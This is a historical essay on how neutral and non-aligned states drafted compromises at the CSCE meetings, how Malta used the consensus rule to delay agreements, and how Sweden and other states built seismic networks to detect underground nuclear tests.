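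The N+N group also failed to keep a common position. On 20 February its members decided to keep asking for a substantial document, but Brunner announced in the plenary that day that none was obtainable. To please the Yugoslavs, the group then produced a much shorter paper. Vorontsov said he could accept 95 per cent of it. Goldberg said he could accept 99.5 per cent and lacked only a statement that the meeting had discussed human rights, but the whole dispute was over that statement. On 27 February Bindschedler told his partners that their paper was dead.

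Denmark, on behalf of the European Community, submitted the document that was eventually adopted on 2 March, after the Western and Eastern blocs had reached an informal understanding. A demand from Malta delayed its adoption until 8 March. The concluding document recorded that states had exchanged views and disagreed about how far they had carried out the Final Act, and it scheduled a meeting in Madrid for 1980. Its main political sentences came from the N+N draft of December, but it contained almost nothing new.

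### Why the Belgrade draft failed

Thomas Fischer, a historian of the N+N group, attributes the failure of the February draft mainly to its Western character. In his view, France's intervention supports this, because the French sought a compromise between the N+N states and the Soviet Union, which would have been unnecessary if the N+N paper had already stood midway between the Western and Soviet positions.

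Gilde disagrees. He regards the French move as electoral politics and blames the outcome in Belgrade on the Soviet refusal to bargain and the West's failure to agree on a draft of its own. He does not claim that the group was impartial, since all its members except Yugoslavia were as Western in their politics and economies as the NATO countries. But the same Western leaning did not stop them from mediating successfully in Geneva, Madrid and Vienna, so it cannot by itself explain the failure in Belgrade.

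Vorontsov's complaint to Korhonen and the confidence-building measures in the draft both give Fischer some support. The N+N states knew Moscow had refused to discuss the measures, but included them because they wanted them. To that extent, the paper was a list of their own demands as well as a compromise.

But a more modest draft would probably have failed too. Vorontsov refused to list principles that Brezhnev had signed in 1975, while Goldberg insisted on mentioning human rights, and no wording could satisfy both. Western disunity therefore seems the weaker of Gilde's two explanations. An early and ambitious NATO draft would have made the N+N paper look more moderate, but it would not have given the Soviet Union a reason to accept human rights language. However, Gilde worked without Soviet files, so his evidence for Soviet intentions is mostly what Soviet diplomats chose to tell the neutrals.

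### Madrid: a draft that survived martial law

The second follow-up meeting opened in Madrid in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After a year of negotiation, the N+N states had drafted a nearly complete concluding document. On 13 December 1981, the Polish government imposed martial law and interned thousands of members of the independent trade union Solidarity. The N+N group still tabled its draft three days later.

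The neutral and non-aligned group submitted its draft at a very bad time, the week martial law was imposed in Poland. In February 1982 Western foreign ministers came to Madrid to condemn the repression, and their delegations refused to continue drafting as usual. In March the participants adjourned until November, but the draft remained under consideration, so the delegations did not have to start again when they returned.

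Western governments then asked for amendments, including some on trade union rights. The N+N states submitted a revised draft in March 1983. The Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, proposed the last compromises in June, and the meeting closed in September after another delay by Malta. According to CVCE's *The continuation of the CSCE process*, the 35 states acknowledged in the final text that there were serious deficiencies in how they had carried out the Final Act. The Soviet Union had refused any such assessment in Belgrade.

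The result was better in 1983 than in 1978, even though East-West relations were worse, because the Soviet Union now wanted a conference on military security in Europe. Western governments would agree to one only as part of a balanced document, so the drafters could trade it for further commitments and meetings on human rights. No such trade had been possible in 1978, when the Soviet Union wanted only to end the meeting.

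### The Stockholm conference

The conference the Soviet Union had sought met in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986. It was to agree on confidence- and security-building measures first and leave disarmament for later. The neutral and non-aligned states had wanted stronger measures since Geneva, and the results went well beyond the measures they had failed to get in Belgrade.

| | Soviet position, June 1974 | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
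|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 10 days | 21 days | 42 days |
| Threshold | An army corps | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | 100 km from the border | 250 km from the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Not offered | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation to larger exercises |
| Inspection on request | None | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

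The inspection rule was the greatest change, because a government that suspected a hidden exercise could now send its own officers to look. The N+N states had kept the subject on the agenda for over a decade, but they could not have obtained this concession by drafting, because it depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

### Did the group still matter in Vienna?

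By the time the third follow-up meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, the two blocs were finding it easier to talk to each other directly. Western and Eastern delegations submitted seven joint proposals, their first in the CSCE. Fischer, quoted by Kai Habel in Hechenblaikner and Brait, concludes that the conference needed neutral mediators less than before.

By the summer of 1987, delegations at the Vienna follow-up meeting had put forward 154 proposals, which had to be reduced to one document. That July, Austria and Switzerland submitted a comprehensive draft on human rights. Most of it entered the concluding document, according to the Graduate Institute's *The CSCE Follow-up Meeting in Vienna (1986-1989)*. On 13 May 1988, the neutral and non-aligned (N+N) coordinators presented the first full draft of the concluding document.

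However, the most original part of the Vienna document came from the European Community. Its twelve members proposed a procedure by which any state could ask another for information about a human rights case, demand a bilateral meeting and inform all the other participants. Their disagreements over the details show why a coordinator was useful. In February 1988 they gave a paper on the procedure to the Austrian diplomat Rudolf Torovsky, who was coordinating that part of the text, but then found that they still disagreed among themselves and asked him to hold it back.

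The N+N states were also less united than before. Their dispute over whether to join the talks on conventional forces took up months of the meeting. The Swiss also worried about the growing weight of military subjects. Small states had little to offer in that field, and if it crowded out the other baskets, there would be fewer concessions to trade across them.

The coordinators hoped to finish in the summer of 1988, but the United States withheld its agreement until January 1989 while it negotiated directly with the Soviet Union over Soviet human rights practice and a proposal to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. Matthias Peter, also in Hechenblaikner and Brait, shows that the delay annoyed West Germany, which thought the N+N draft already good enough. The neutrals could do nothing to speed up US agreement. The delegates adopted the document on 15 January, once Washington had agreed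 to the Moscow conference.

### When drafting by third parties worked

Gilde thinks mediation can succeed only if both sides are basically willing to compromise. In Geneva and Madrid they were willing because each bloc wanted something it could get only in a joint document. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of borders in 1974 and a military conference in 1983. A third party could then write down the exchange, and both sides found its draft easier to accept than a text from their opponent.

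The drafters also needed to know reliably what each side would accept. By July 1974 Washington and Moscow had already done much of the bargaining. Brunner's package of July 1977 looked equally balanced, but he had not tested the whole of it on anyone. Because it failed, the group lost its standing for the rest of the preparatory talks.

Compromises on procedure were easier to draft than compromises on substance. In December 1977, when the Belgrade meeting was stuck over how to organise its remaining work, the delegates agreed on a four-sentence compromise during a coffee break, and an Austrian read it out. The Soviet Union got a statement that the review of past conduct was over, and the United States got a sentence allowing any delegation to raise any subject in the plenary. Each could accept the other's sentence because neither had to change its domestic policies.

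Finally, the group had to remain the only plausible source of a compromise. It lost that position in Belgrade when France produced a rival text and Switzerland publicly abandoned the common line. The consensus rule let the N+N states refuse a bad agreement, but it gave them no way to make the two blocs wait for their draft.

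## One state against the rest: Malta and the consensus rule

Between 1973 and 1983 Malta delayed the end of four CSCE meetings. It had about 300,000 people and paid 0.2 per cent of the conference's costs, while the United States and the Soviet Union paid 8.8 per cent each. It belonged to the neutral and non-aligned group, but the other members usually would not support its demands.

The consensus rule let any state stop a decision by objecting, without having to show that the decision would harm it. According to Ghebali (2021), in *The Diplomacy of Détente*, NATO members had at first proposed consensus only for major issues, with a qualified majority for procedural ones. Under that system, some of Malta's demands, such as those about who could address the conference, might have gone to a vote. But the delegates adopted consensus for every decision, so a state could block a text it did not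 oppose in order to get something else.

### What Mintoff wanted

Dom Mintoff became prime minister of Malta in 1971 and set out to give the island its own foreign policy. He complained that NATO was using the British base there cheaply without guaranteeing Malta's security, and expelled the alliance's local commander. He gave little thought to the CSCE until about two weeks before the preparatory talks, when the Italian diplomat Luigi Ferraris came to urge him to take part. Italy wanted support for making Italian an official language of the conference.

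Mintoff sent Evarist Saliba, his representative at the United Nations in Geneva. Saliba recalled in an interview for Němcová that his instructions were that, for Malta, security in Europe meant nothing without security in the Mediterranean. The commander of the American Sixth Fleet had said that the confrontation between East and West was shifting south from Germany, and the Soviet Union was building a deep-water navy that would need Mediterranean bases.

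Mintoff wanted the conference to put Mediterranean security on its agenda and to admit the Arab states on the coast, but not Israel. He also wanted the American and Soviet fleets to leave. Over Christmas 1972 he told Saliba that any reductions agreed at the Vienna troop talks, in which Malta had no seat, should apply to the Mediterranean too, and that the sea should be free of nuclear weapons. Saliba thought some of these ideas far-fetched.

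Algeria and Tunisia were also lobbying for a hearing. They argued that North Africans had twice fought for Europe's freedom in less than a century, and that détente in Europe would be incomplete while the Arab-Israeli conflict continued nearby. Both superpowers were wary because a debate on the Mediterranean would bring up their fleets, and the Arab-Israeli conflict could disrupt the East-West talks.

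### Dipoli, 1973

By the spring of 1973 Saliba had obtained references to the Mediterranean in the plans for the security and economic baskets. Switzerland and Austria, both landlocked, were the first to speak in favour. Then Mintoff insisted on full participation for the Arab states, which would have given each of them a veto over every subject, including Germany. Saliba offered him five alternative wordings that did not exclude Israel, and Mintoff rejected them all.

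Saliba submitted the proposal on 29 May, and no delegation supported it. The Spanish ambassador said that Spain had embassies in all the Arab states concerned and that none of those states wanted to be a participant. Algerian and Tunisian diplomats were telling Western delegations that they had come only to observe, but one of them privately urged Saliba to keep pressing. The Soviet delegate, Lev Mendelevich, warned Saliba that he was about to be very cruel, then asked the meeting how one small country dared to stop a war-torn continent from reaching agreement.

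Romania ended the deadlock by sending a senior official to Malta. Saliba believed that Mintoff could give in once someone had come to talk to him. The other delegates heard of the settlement before Saliba did. On the last day they called a long coffee break so that Mintoff could telephone Saliba and give him permission to join the consensus.

The talks closed on 8 June, ten days after the proposal. The delegates recognised in the Blue Book a relationship between security in Europe and in the Mediterranean. They also agreed that the conference would hear the views of non-participating states on its agenda items, in whatever way it chose.

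Before the foreign ministers met in July, Rogers told Nixon that Mintoff might again insist on a hearing for the Arab states (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). He did, proposing that the Algerian and Tunisian ministers speak. When Israel asked for the same right, Malta objected. Gromyko told the meeting that the consensus rule was good in itself but that a delegation could make it "nonsensical" by blocking everything. The ministers ended the meeting by recording that they had not agreed.

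In Geneva the delegates invited Algeria and Tunisia to make statements to the committees on security and economic cooperation. The Algerians called their status a masterpiece of ambiguity. Other Mediterranean states could also make statements if a participant sponsored them, and Israel, Egypt, Syria and Morocco did so.

### Geneva, July 1975

Malta now wanted a permanent committee on the Mediterranean, a role for the Gulf states and the gradual withdrawal of foreign forces. It had most leverage in the summer of 1975. On 24 June the European Community's foreign ministers said they hoped to hold the Helsinki summit by the end of July, according to Hansard (1975), the British parliamentary record. By 10 July the delegates were considering opening it on 30 July, and Kissinger told Gromyko that only Malta was holding up agreement on the date, according to a record of their conversation published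 by the Ford Library.

Gromyko's side wanted to isolate Malta and, if necessary, go to Helsinki without it. Kissinger refused, according to a report to President Ford, *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. He argued that proceeding without Malta would violate the consensus rule, that many smaller allies and the neutrals would reject it, and that it could set a precedent in other international bodies that the United States might regret.

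On 10 and 11 July negotiators drafted two paragraphs on continuing contacts with the Mediterranean states. Mintoff's envoy said Malta would accept the paragraphs and the summit date if the text also listed reducing armed forces in the region as a purpose of these contacts. France and Britain opposed the addition, and the West Germans planned to persuade Mintoff through Willy Brandt. The next day the French softened their opposition because they feared for their relations with Arab governments that were praising Mintoff, and the Germans dropped their plan. Kissinger told his delegation that it could help look for a compromise but should not lead.

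The same day, 12 July, Kissinger discussed the text with the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, at Heathrow Airport. Kissinger thought it ridiculous to hold up the conference over a paragraph that promised only further contacts. Callaghan agreed that it meant nothing but expected Mintoff to treat it as significant. A few hours later, the Office of the Historian records, the NATO delegations accepted the Maltese wording unchanged. They expected all 35 states to adopt it on 14 July.

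The Final Act therefore mentions reducing armed forces in the Mediterranean, but no state promised to withdraw any ships. Ghebali calls the Mediterranean declaration toothless.

### Belgrade, 1978

At the Belgrade meeting, Malta proposed a standing committee of all the coastal states, with a secretariat in Valletta. No other participant accepted the idea. In December 1977, France, Italy, Portugal, Turkey, Spain and Yugoslavia instead offered a meeting of experts in Malta on economic, scientific and cultural cooperation. They also suggested a separate political meeting of the Mediterranean states.

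The two blocs agreed on a concluding document at the beginning of March, but Malta still insisted on a committee. Its delegate, Victor Gauci, threatened to veto the next follow-up meeting, in Madrid, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks*. The conference was already two weeks overdue. Malta gave way on 8 March, after a six-day delay, in return for the meeting of experts and a promise that delegates would discuss Mediterranean security in Madrid.

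The experts met in Valletta in February and March 1979. Malta's proposals included a jointly run Mediterranean broadcasting service, a press agency and regional medical centres. Most of the Arab states stayed away because they were divided over the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. The participants listed thirteen areas for cooperation but preferred to leave the work to existing international organisations.

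### Madrid, 1983

On 15 July 1983, after more than thirty months, the other delegations in Madrid had an agreed text. Malta refused to accept it without satisfaction on five points:

- regular talks between Europe and the Mediterranean states, beginning with a meeting on security for all coastal states;
- further economic, scientific and cultural cooperation;
- recognition of Malta's status as a neutral and non-aligned country;
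- confidence-building measures in the Mediterranean;
- a call for arms reductions in all parts of the world.

This time the other states prepared to go ahead without Malta. Officials in the meeting's secretariat worked out an arrangement for 34 states to begin carrying out the document, including its plan for the Stockholm conference, while they waited for Malta's consent. Romania, which cared most about the rules of procedure, was the last to approve it. On 25 August Spain used ordinary diplomatic channels to invite the foreign ministers to a closing session, so that the invitation did not have to come from the meeting itself. This was risky because Malta could still have objected to the session.

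Malta accepted the document on 6 September in exchange for a statement by the chairman that the participants were ready to support Malta's initiatives "when appropriate". The other participants had been offering this solution since 28 July. At the Americans' suggestion, Austria added that no gathering arising from the statement would count as a CSCE meeting unless all 35 states agreed. In the concluding document, the states "take note" of Malta's declaration of neutrality and schedule a seminar in Venice to follow up the Valletta meeting.

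| Meeting | Malta's main demand | Delay | What Malta received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipoli, 1973 | Full participation for Arab coastal states | Up to 10 days | A hearing for non-participating states |
| Geneva, 1975 | Reduction of armed forces in the Mediterranean | About 4 days | Its own wording, without any obligation to act |
| Belgrade, 1978 | A permanent Mediterranean committee | 6 days | A meeting of experts in Valletta |
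| Madrid, 1983 | Five points, including a security meeting of coastal states | 53 days | A statement by the chairman |

### How much the others would pay

Once the other states had agreed among themselves, they could wait for Malta to give in, meet some of its demands, or proceed without it. They had no reason to meet a demand if waiting or proceeding without Malta would harm their interests less.

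One more objection makes little difference early in a negotiation, when delegates are still arguing about other things, but it can be far more disruptive just before a fixed date. In July 1975 dozens of leaders were planning to be in Helsinki on the 30th, and a week's delay could have meant postponing the summit. Malta also gained by being the last to agree, since the bargain among the other 34 states now depended on its consent. It was also less impatient for the summit than the Soviet Union, which was especially eager for it to take place.

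Proceeding without Malta also had serious drawbacks in 1975, for the reasons Kissinger gave Ford. Because both alternatives were unattractive, the other states accepted Malta's exact words. In Belgrade, Ghebali notes, the threat to block the outcome carried less weight because the delegates had so little to show for five months of work. Malta came away with a meeting that six countries had offered in December. In Madrid, the arrangement for 34 states made it easier to proceed without Malta, although they could not have presented the result as a CSCE decision. Malta then accepted an offer it had refused for weeks.

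The other states usually gave in because Malta would settle for a sentence in a non-binding document. They found that easier to accept than even a few days of uncertainty, and they could dilute the sentence with phrases such as "when appropriate". They resisted a permanent committee every time, because it would have let Malta press its demands all year round. But even small concessions gave Malta a reason to hold out again at the next meeting. The Austrian statement of 1983 was meant to prevent this by making clear that Malta had gained no right to another meeting.

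### Protection or blackmail

The best argument for Malta is that the blocs were ignoring a real danger. They were discussing armies in central Europe and exercises on land while their fleets faced each other around Malta, which has no land border. Malta's foreign minister later asked why states that would admit observers to their military activities on land would not admit them to naval activities. If the conference had decided by vote instead of consensus, the superpowers and their allies could have removed the subject from the agenda. Bürgisser and Zala present the search for consensus as an attempt to accommodate the interests of Malta and the Holy See as well as those of the superpowers.

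Malta's persistence also had some lasting effect. The Mediterranean became a regular item at the follow-up meetings, and several Arab states and Israel are now formal partners of the CSCE's successor. Saliba recalled that Egyptian and Israeli delegates sat side by side throughout a 1990 meeting in Mallorca and debated with the Europeans.

Ghebali, however, describes Malta's method as "consensus under threat of non-consensus", a form of blackmail that turns a search for common ground back into a unanimity requirement. The rules already let a state disagree more mildly, by joining the consensus and registering a formal reservation. Turkey did this in 1975 when it declared that the Final Act would not apply to its relations with the government of Cyprus. Cyprus replied with its own statement, and both states signed. A reservation would have protected Malta from unwelcome commitments, but it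 would not have made the other states discuss the Mediterranean.

American diplomats also questioned Mintoff's motives. MaltaToday's *Dom Mintoff*, an article based on their telegrams, portrays him as eager to get money from any country that would give it. But Malta is not known to have asked for money at any of the four meetings, so this reputation explains the irritation he caused better than it explains his demands.

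Larger states also withheld consent to get something else, as Western governments did over conference dates and the United States did in Vienna in 1988, so it is hard to condemn Malta just for linking one subject to another. The stronger criticism is that Malta pressed demands that had no prospect of acceptance, such as full Arab participation without Israel, after Saliba had warned that they would fail. Mintoff could have secured the hearing for Arab states without blocking consensus.

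### From the 1992 exception to Malta's chairmanship

War in Yugoslavia led the CSCE states to limit the veto. In Prague in January 1992, they agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They could issue political declarations or take other political steps outside its territory, but not intervene inside it. That July they used this exception, known as consensus minus one, to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro.

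The consensus-minus-one exception would not have applied to Malta, which had only refused to agree to new texts. It also fails when the accused state has a single ally willing to object. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) could not use the exception against Russia because Belarus would have blocked it. The CSCE had become the OSCE at the start of 1995, and it now has 57 participating states.

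Russia used its own veto repeatedly. It refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, whose mandate ended on 31 March 2022. In the following years, the participants failed to agree on an annual budget. Other states sometimes found ways around the veto. In November 2022 they started a new programme in Ukraine with voluntary contributions, which required no common budget.

The participating states could not get around the consensus rule when choosing a chair, the country whose foreign minister leads the OSCE for a year. Estonia was the only candidate for 2024, and Russia would not accept it. Estonia's NATO membership cannot fully explain the refusal, since North Macedonia, also a member, was chairing the OSCE in 2023, having been chosen before the invasion of Ukraine. By November 2023 the OSCE was weeks away from having no chair, and the terms of its four senior officials were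 about to expire.

The governments turned to Malta, which belonged to the European Union but was neutral and outside NATO. Russia agreed, and the ministers confirmed the choice at a meeting in Skopje that ended on 1 December. They extended the four officials' terms by only nine months, so the posts fell vacant in September 2024. In December Malta's foreign minister, Ian Borg, hosted the annual ministerial meeting, where all 57 states agreed on four successors but still had no agreed budget.

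## Independent science: neutral states and the detection of nuclear tests

Malta could delay an agreement because the CSCE needed its consent. No neutral state had that power over a ban on nuclear tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating in 1958. But the three governments disagreed about whether anyone could detect a secret underground test, and Sweden in particular could help answer that technical question.

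Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris, and the sound of an explosion at sea travels far through the water. A deep underground explosion keeps its debris in the rock, so outsiders can detect it only by the seismic waves it sends through the earth. The United States carried out the first fully contained test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of chemical explosive. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 400 kilometres away. After seismologists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). Because the commission also built the bombs, other governments had reason to want measurements from someone else.

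### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A seismometer records movements of the ground. Body waves, which travel through the earth's interior, arrive first, and surface waves follow along the outer layers in slower, longer swings. Seismologists measure the two separately and give each a magnitude, on a scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave.

An explosion pushes rock outward from a small space in a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other along a fault. This takes longer and involves a larger area, so it produces stronger surface waves. If two events have the same body-wave magnitude but one has a much lower surface-wave magnitude, that one is probably an explosion.

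The comparison becomes difficult for small explosions, whose surface waves are lost in the background noise of wind, sea and traffic. Seismologists using records from Sweden's Hagfors observatory treated the missing waves as evidence. If an earthquake with the same body waves would have produced surface waves above the noise, their absence points to an explosion. For one set of North American events, this extended the method's range by about half a magnitude, according to *Seismic event identification by negative evidence*.

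Seismologists can also pick out weaker signals with an array, a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time. Analysts shift the recordings until the wave lines up and then add them together, which strengthens the signal and cancels much of the noise. The delays between instruments also show the direction the wave came from.

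### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude with the formula m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold.

The constants depend on the rock. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) cites values of 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada.

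| Yield | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 10 kilotons | 4.45 + 0.75 = 5.20 | 3.92 + 0.81 = 4.73 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 |

The same bomb produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada because the old, stable rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less of the energy. An analyst who used the Nevada constants for a 10-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated its yield at about 38 kilotons. The error mattered politically after 1974, when the superpowers agreed to limit their underground tests to 150 kilotons. With the Nevada constants, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have looked like one of about 470 kilotons. Some Americans accused the Soviet Union of violating the agreement. Evernden and Marsh (1987) were still explaining the difference between the sites to a wider scientific audience in *Physics Today*.

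The difference had already caused distrust in 1960. Soviet delegates reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced the same signal as a 5-kiloton explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. The American physicist Albert Latter would not accept this because they had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable given what seismologists now know about the two sites.

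Latter had also helped to develop the theory of decoupling, or muffling. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity presses less violently on the surrounding rock and sends out weaker waves. A fully muffled 5-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 3 to 3.5, compared with about 5 for an ordinary one at Semipalatinsk. The muffled test would be hard to find among the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts of that size.

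A state might also try to hide a test in the seismic signal of an earthquake. In 1979 a large array in Norway recorded an earthquake in the Soviet Far East and, a minute later, a Soviet test of less than one kiloton. The earthquake dominated the frequencies that analysts normally used, but the explosion showed up clearly at higher ones, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian institute that ran the array.

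### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev in 1958 to hold a conference of scientific experts, according to the National Security Archive. The conference met in Geneva that July with experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries, and none from a neutral one. They considered a worldwide network of up to 180 control posts, which would have identified about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Soviet experts estimated that 20 a year would remain unidentified, while American experts estimated 100. Each of these might require an inspection, so the American estimate implied many more foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

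By 1962 the three nuclear powers had not settled the question or set up the control body they had planned for Vienna. In March that year a new committee of eighteen nations began work on disarmament in Geneva. Besides members of the two alliances, it included Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Delegates called these eight the non-aligned members, although Sweden was neutral.

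In April the United States and Britain argued that a treaty needed international inspection inside the Soviet Union, because the instruments of the time often could not distinguish natural events from artificial ones. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet foreign minister rejected this. On 16 April the eight offered a compromise in a joint memorandum. The control system would use existing national observation posts, and new ones if the parties agreed. An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would examine the data and report on suspicious events. A state would have to give the commission the facts it needed to explain such an event, and could invite it to visit the site.

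The proposal covered all nuclear tests, including those in the atmosphere, as the British minister Edward Heath confirmed in Hansard (1962). Both sides praised it and then disagreed about what it meant:

- The Soviet delegate said that the eight had proposed national observation posts instead of an international network, and accepted this as a basis for a treaty, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee.
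- The British delegate, Joseph Godber, found three principles in the same text: an international detection system, an international commission and inspection. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee recorded his complaint that the Soviets kept accusing him of inflexibility.

The main dispute was about "invitational inspection". The Soviet Union interpreted this to mean that a state could decline to invite the commission. The Americans disagreed, and could argue that a state obliged to explain an event might be able to do so only by letting inspectors in. The wording supported both interpretations because it made the explanation compulsory and the invitation optional.

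A Western speaker in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee acknowledged that the eight had said they were offering new ideas, not a complete blueprint. The memorandum's vagueness made it acceptable to both sides but also let them avoid a decision. When the neutral and non-aligned states presented their CSCE package in 1974, the superpowers had already done much of the bargaining. In 1962 the superpowers had not agreed on the central point, and the eight could not settle it by drafting.

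The memorandum still influenced how the superpowers argued. American delegates in Geneva advised Washington that any new proposal should be "at least superficially" related to it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. They were comfortable as long as the Soviets insisted on invitational inspection before discussing anything else. But they warned that the United States would be in a difficult position if Moscow instead drafted a treaty based on the memorandum. In 1963 the nuclear powers avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground.

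### Hagfors

A government without its own instruments had to rely on what the nuclear powers told it about underground tests. In August 1965 the foreign ministers of the five Nordic countries, three of which were in NATO, agreed to study whether their region could help detect such tests. In January 1966 Alva Myrdal, a Swedish diplomat who became one of the best-known advocates of nuclear disarmament, chaired a meeting in Stockholm that set up a committee of experts.

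The experts first considered building a common Nordic station. But in June 1967 a newspaper revealed that the United States had offered to pay for a very large array in Norway, and Sweden put forward its own plans for an observatory near Hagfors, in Värmland. The Nordic countries settled for sharing data and holding regular seminars. Ringdal and colleagues report that Ola Dahlman, one of the Swedish experts, recalled no disappointment on the committee about this outcome.

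The Hagfors site was on uniform granite, far from industry, according to Olsson's *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*. Myrdal, by then minister for disarmament, attended the observatory's opening in 1969. The observatory had three stations in a triangle and printed its recordings on paper rolls about 40 centimetres wide, according to Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons in *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks of the Novaya Zemlya explosion of 1973*. The Norwegian array was far larger, with 132 seismometers of its main type spread over an area 110 kilometres across.

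Because Sweden owned Hagfors, it could publish what the observatory found without asking an ally. In July 1985 Swedish scientists announced a Soviet underground explosion near the White Sea the day after it happened. They identified it as nuclear but thought it was a civilian project, probably to divert a river, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Reports Soviet A-Blast Near White Sea* (1985). The announcement was useful to other governments because it made the explosion public without accusing Moscow of testing a weapon.

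By the time Hagfors opened, seismologists had narrowed the technical dispute. In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by experts from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. According to Console's summary, the experts thought that tests of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions. Smaller tests remained difficult to detect, especially if muffled. A network of 50 to 100 good stations could monitor the world effectively.

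### The Group of Scientific Experts

The Soviet bloc saw little need for an international network. When the United Nations (1970) surveyed governments about their seismic stations, Bulgaria replied that each country's own instruments were enough to verify a ban. Swedish scientists therefore looked for a way to cooperate without judging any country's conduct. Dahlman (1971) proposed an experiment in which stations would send their measurements to a data centre. The centre would locate events and distribute the results but would not identify which were explosions.

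After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, Dahlman and his colleague Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, and they wanted a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 April 1976 Sweden submitted draft terms of reference to the disarmament conference in Geneva, the successor to the committee of 1962. *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Basham, 1976) reports that the countries most active in seismic research supported the proposal. The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the group as a way to make at least partial progress while a test ban was unattainable.

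Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the Group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal, from NATO member Norway, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. Experts came from both blocs and from countries such as India, Egypt and Japan.

Finland did not belong to the disarmament conference but took part in the Group by invitation. Its researchers have worked on test monitoring since 1976, funded mainly by the Finnish foreign ministry, according to the University of Helsinki's *Nuclear test monitoring*. In 1985 they completed an array at Sysmä, in southern Finland, with Norwegian help. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, later paid for a link that carried its data to Norway. ARPA also wanted an array in northern Finland, but met political resistance and built it in northern Norway instead.

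The experts' discussions were political as well as technical. A Canadian report by the Earth Physics Branch (1977) shows that Sweden wanted stations to report enough data to identify events early, while Japan objected that this would overload the stations. Later that year, the Americans asked for a list of possible systems to avoid committing themselves to one, while Sweden and Bulgaria wanted a firm recommendation. The Soviet Union insisted on more than one international centre, each fully controlled by its host country, according to another report by the Earth Physics Branch (1977). Sweden offered to host a centre, and the Dutch ambassador welcomed the offer in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.

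In its first report, in March 1978, the Group proposed a network of more than fifty observatories that would send data over the circuits that national weather services already used. Each station would report basic measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength (Level I data), and send the full recording (Level II data) only on request. This reduced the load on telex lines, but analysts often needed the full recording to tell whether an event was an explosion.

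### Three technical tests

The Group tested its design on the whole network three times, using mostly natural earthquakes.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October – December 1984 | April – June 1991 | January 1995 – early 2000 |
| Participants | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 133 stations; 60 countries took part by the end |
| Data | Basic measurements | Basic measurements and sections of full recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations; others on request |
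| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |
| Main result | Exchange was possible, but equipment and standards needed work | One centre would be better than several | A working system ready for a treaty |

The experts unanimously adopted the report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) that contained the instructions for the first test. The weather circuits carried the data as planned, but the test did not include the full recordings because the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, describes the American centre's work.

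Soviet policy changed in July 1986, a year after Gorbachev came to power, when the Soviet ambassador in Geneva, Victor Israelyan, proposed that countries exchange full recordings. Soviet experts, who had stayed away from workshops outside Geneva for years, visited the Norwegian arrays in May 1987. The Group could now redesign the system around Level II data, and it published the new design in 1989.

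In the second test, the four centres analysed the same data and took turns merging their lists of events. The experts concluded that a treaty should have a single centre. They also found the software inadequate for a larger network, since it had to work out which of thousands of signals came from the same event.

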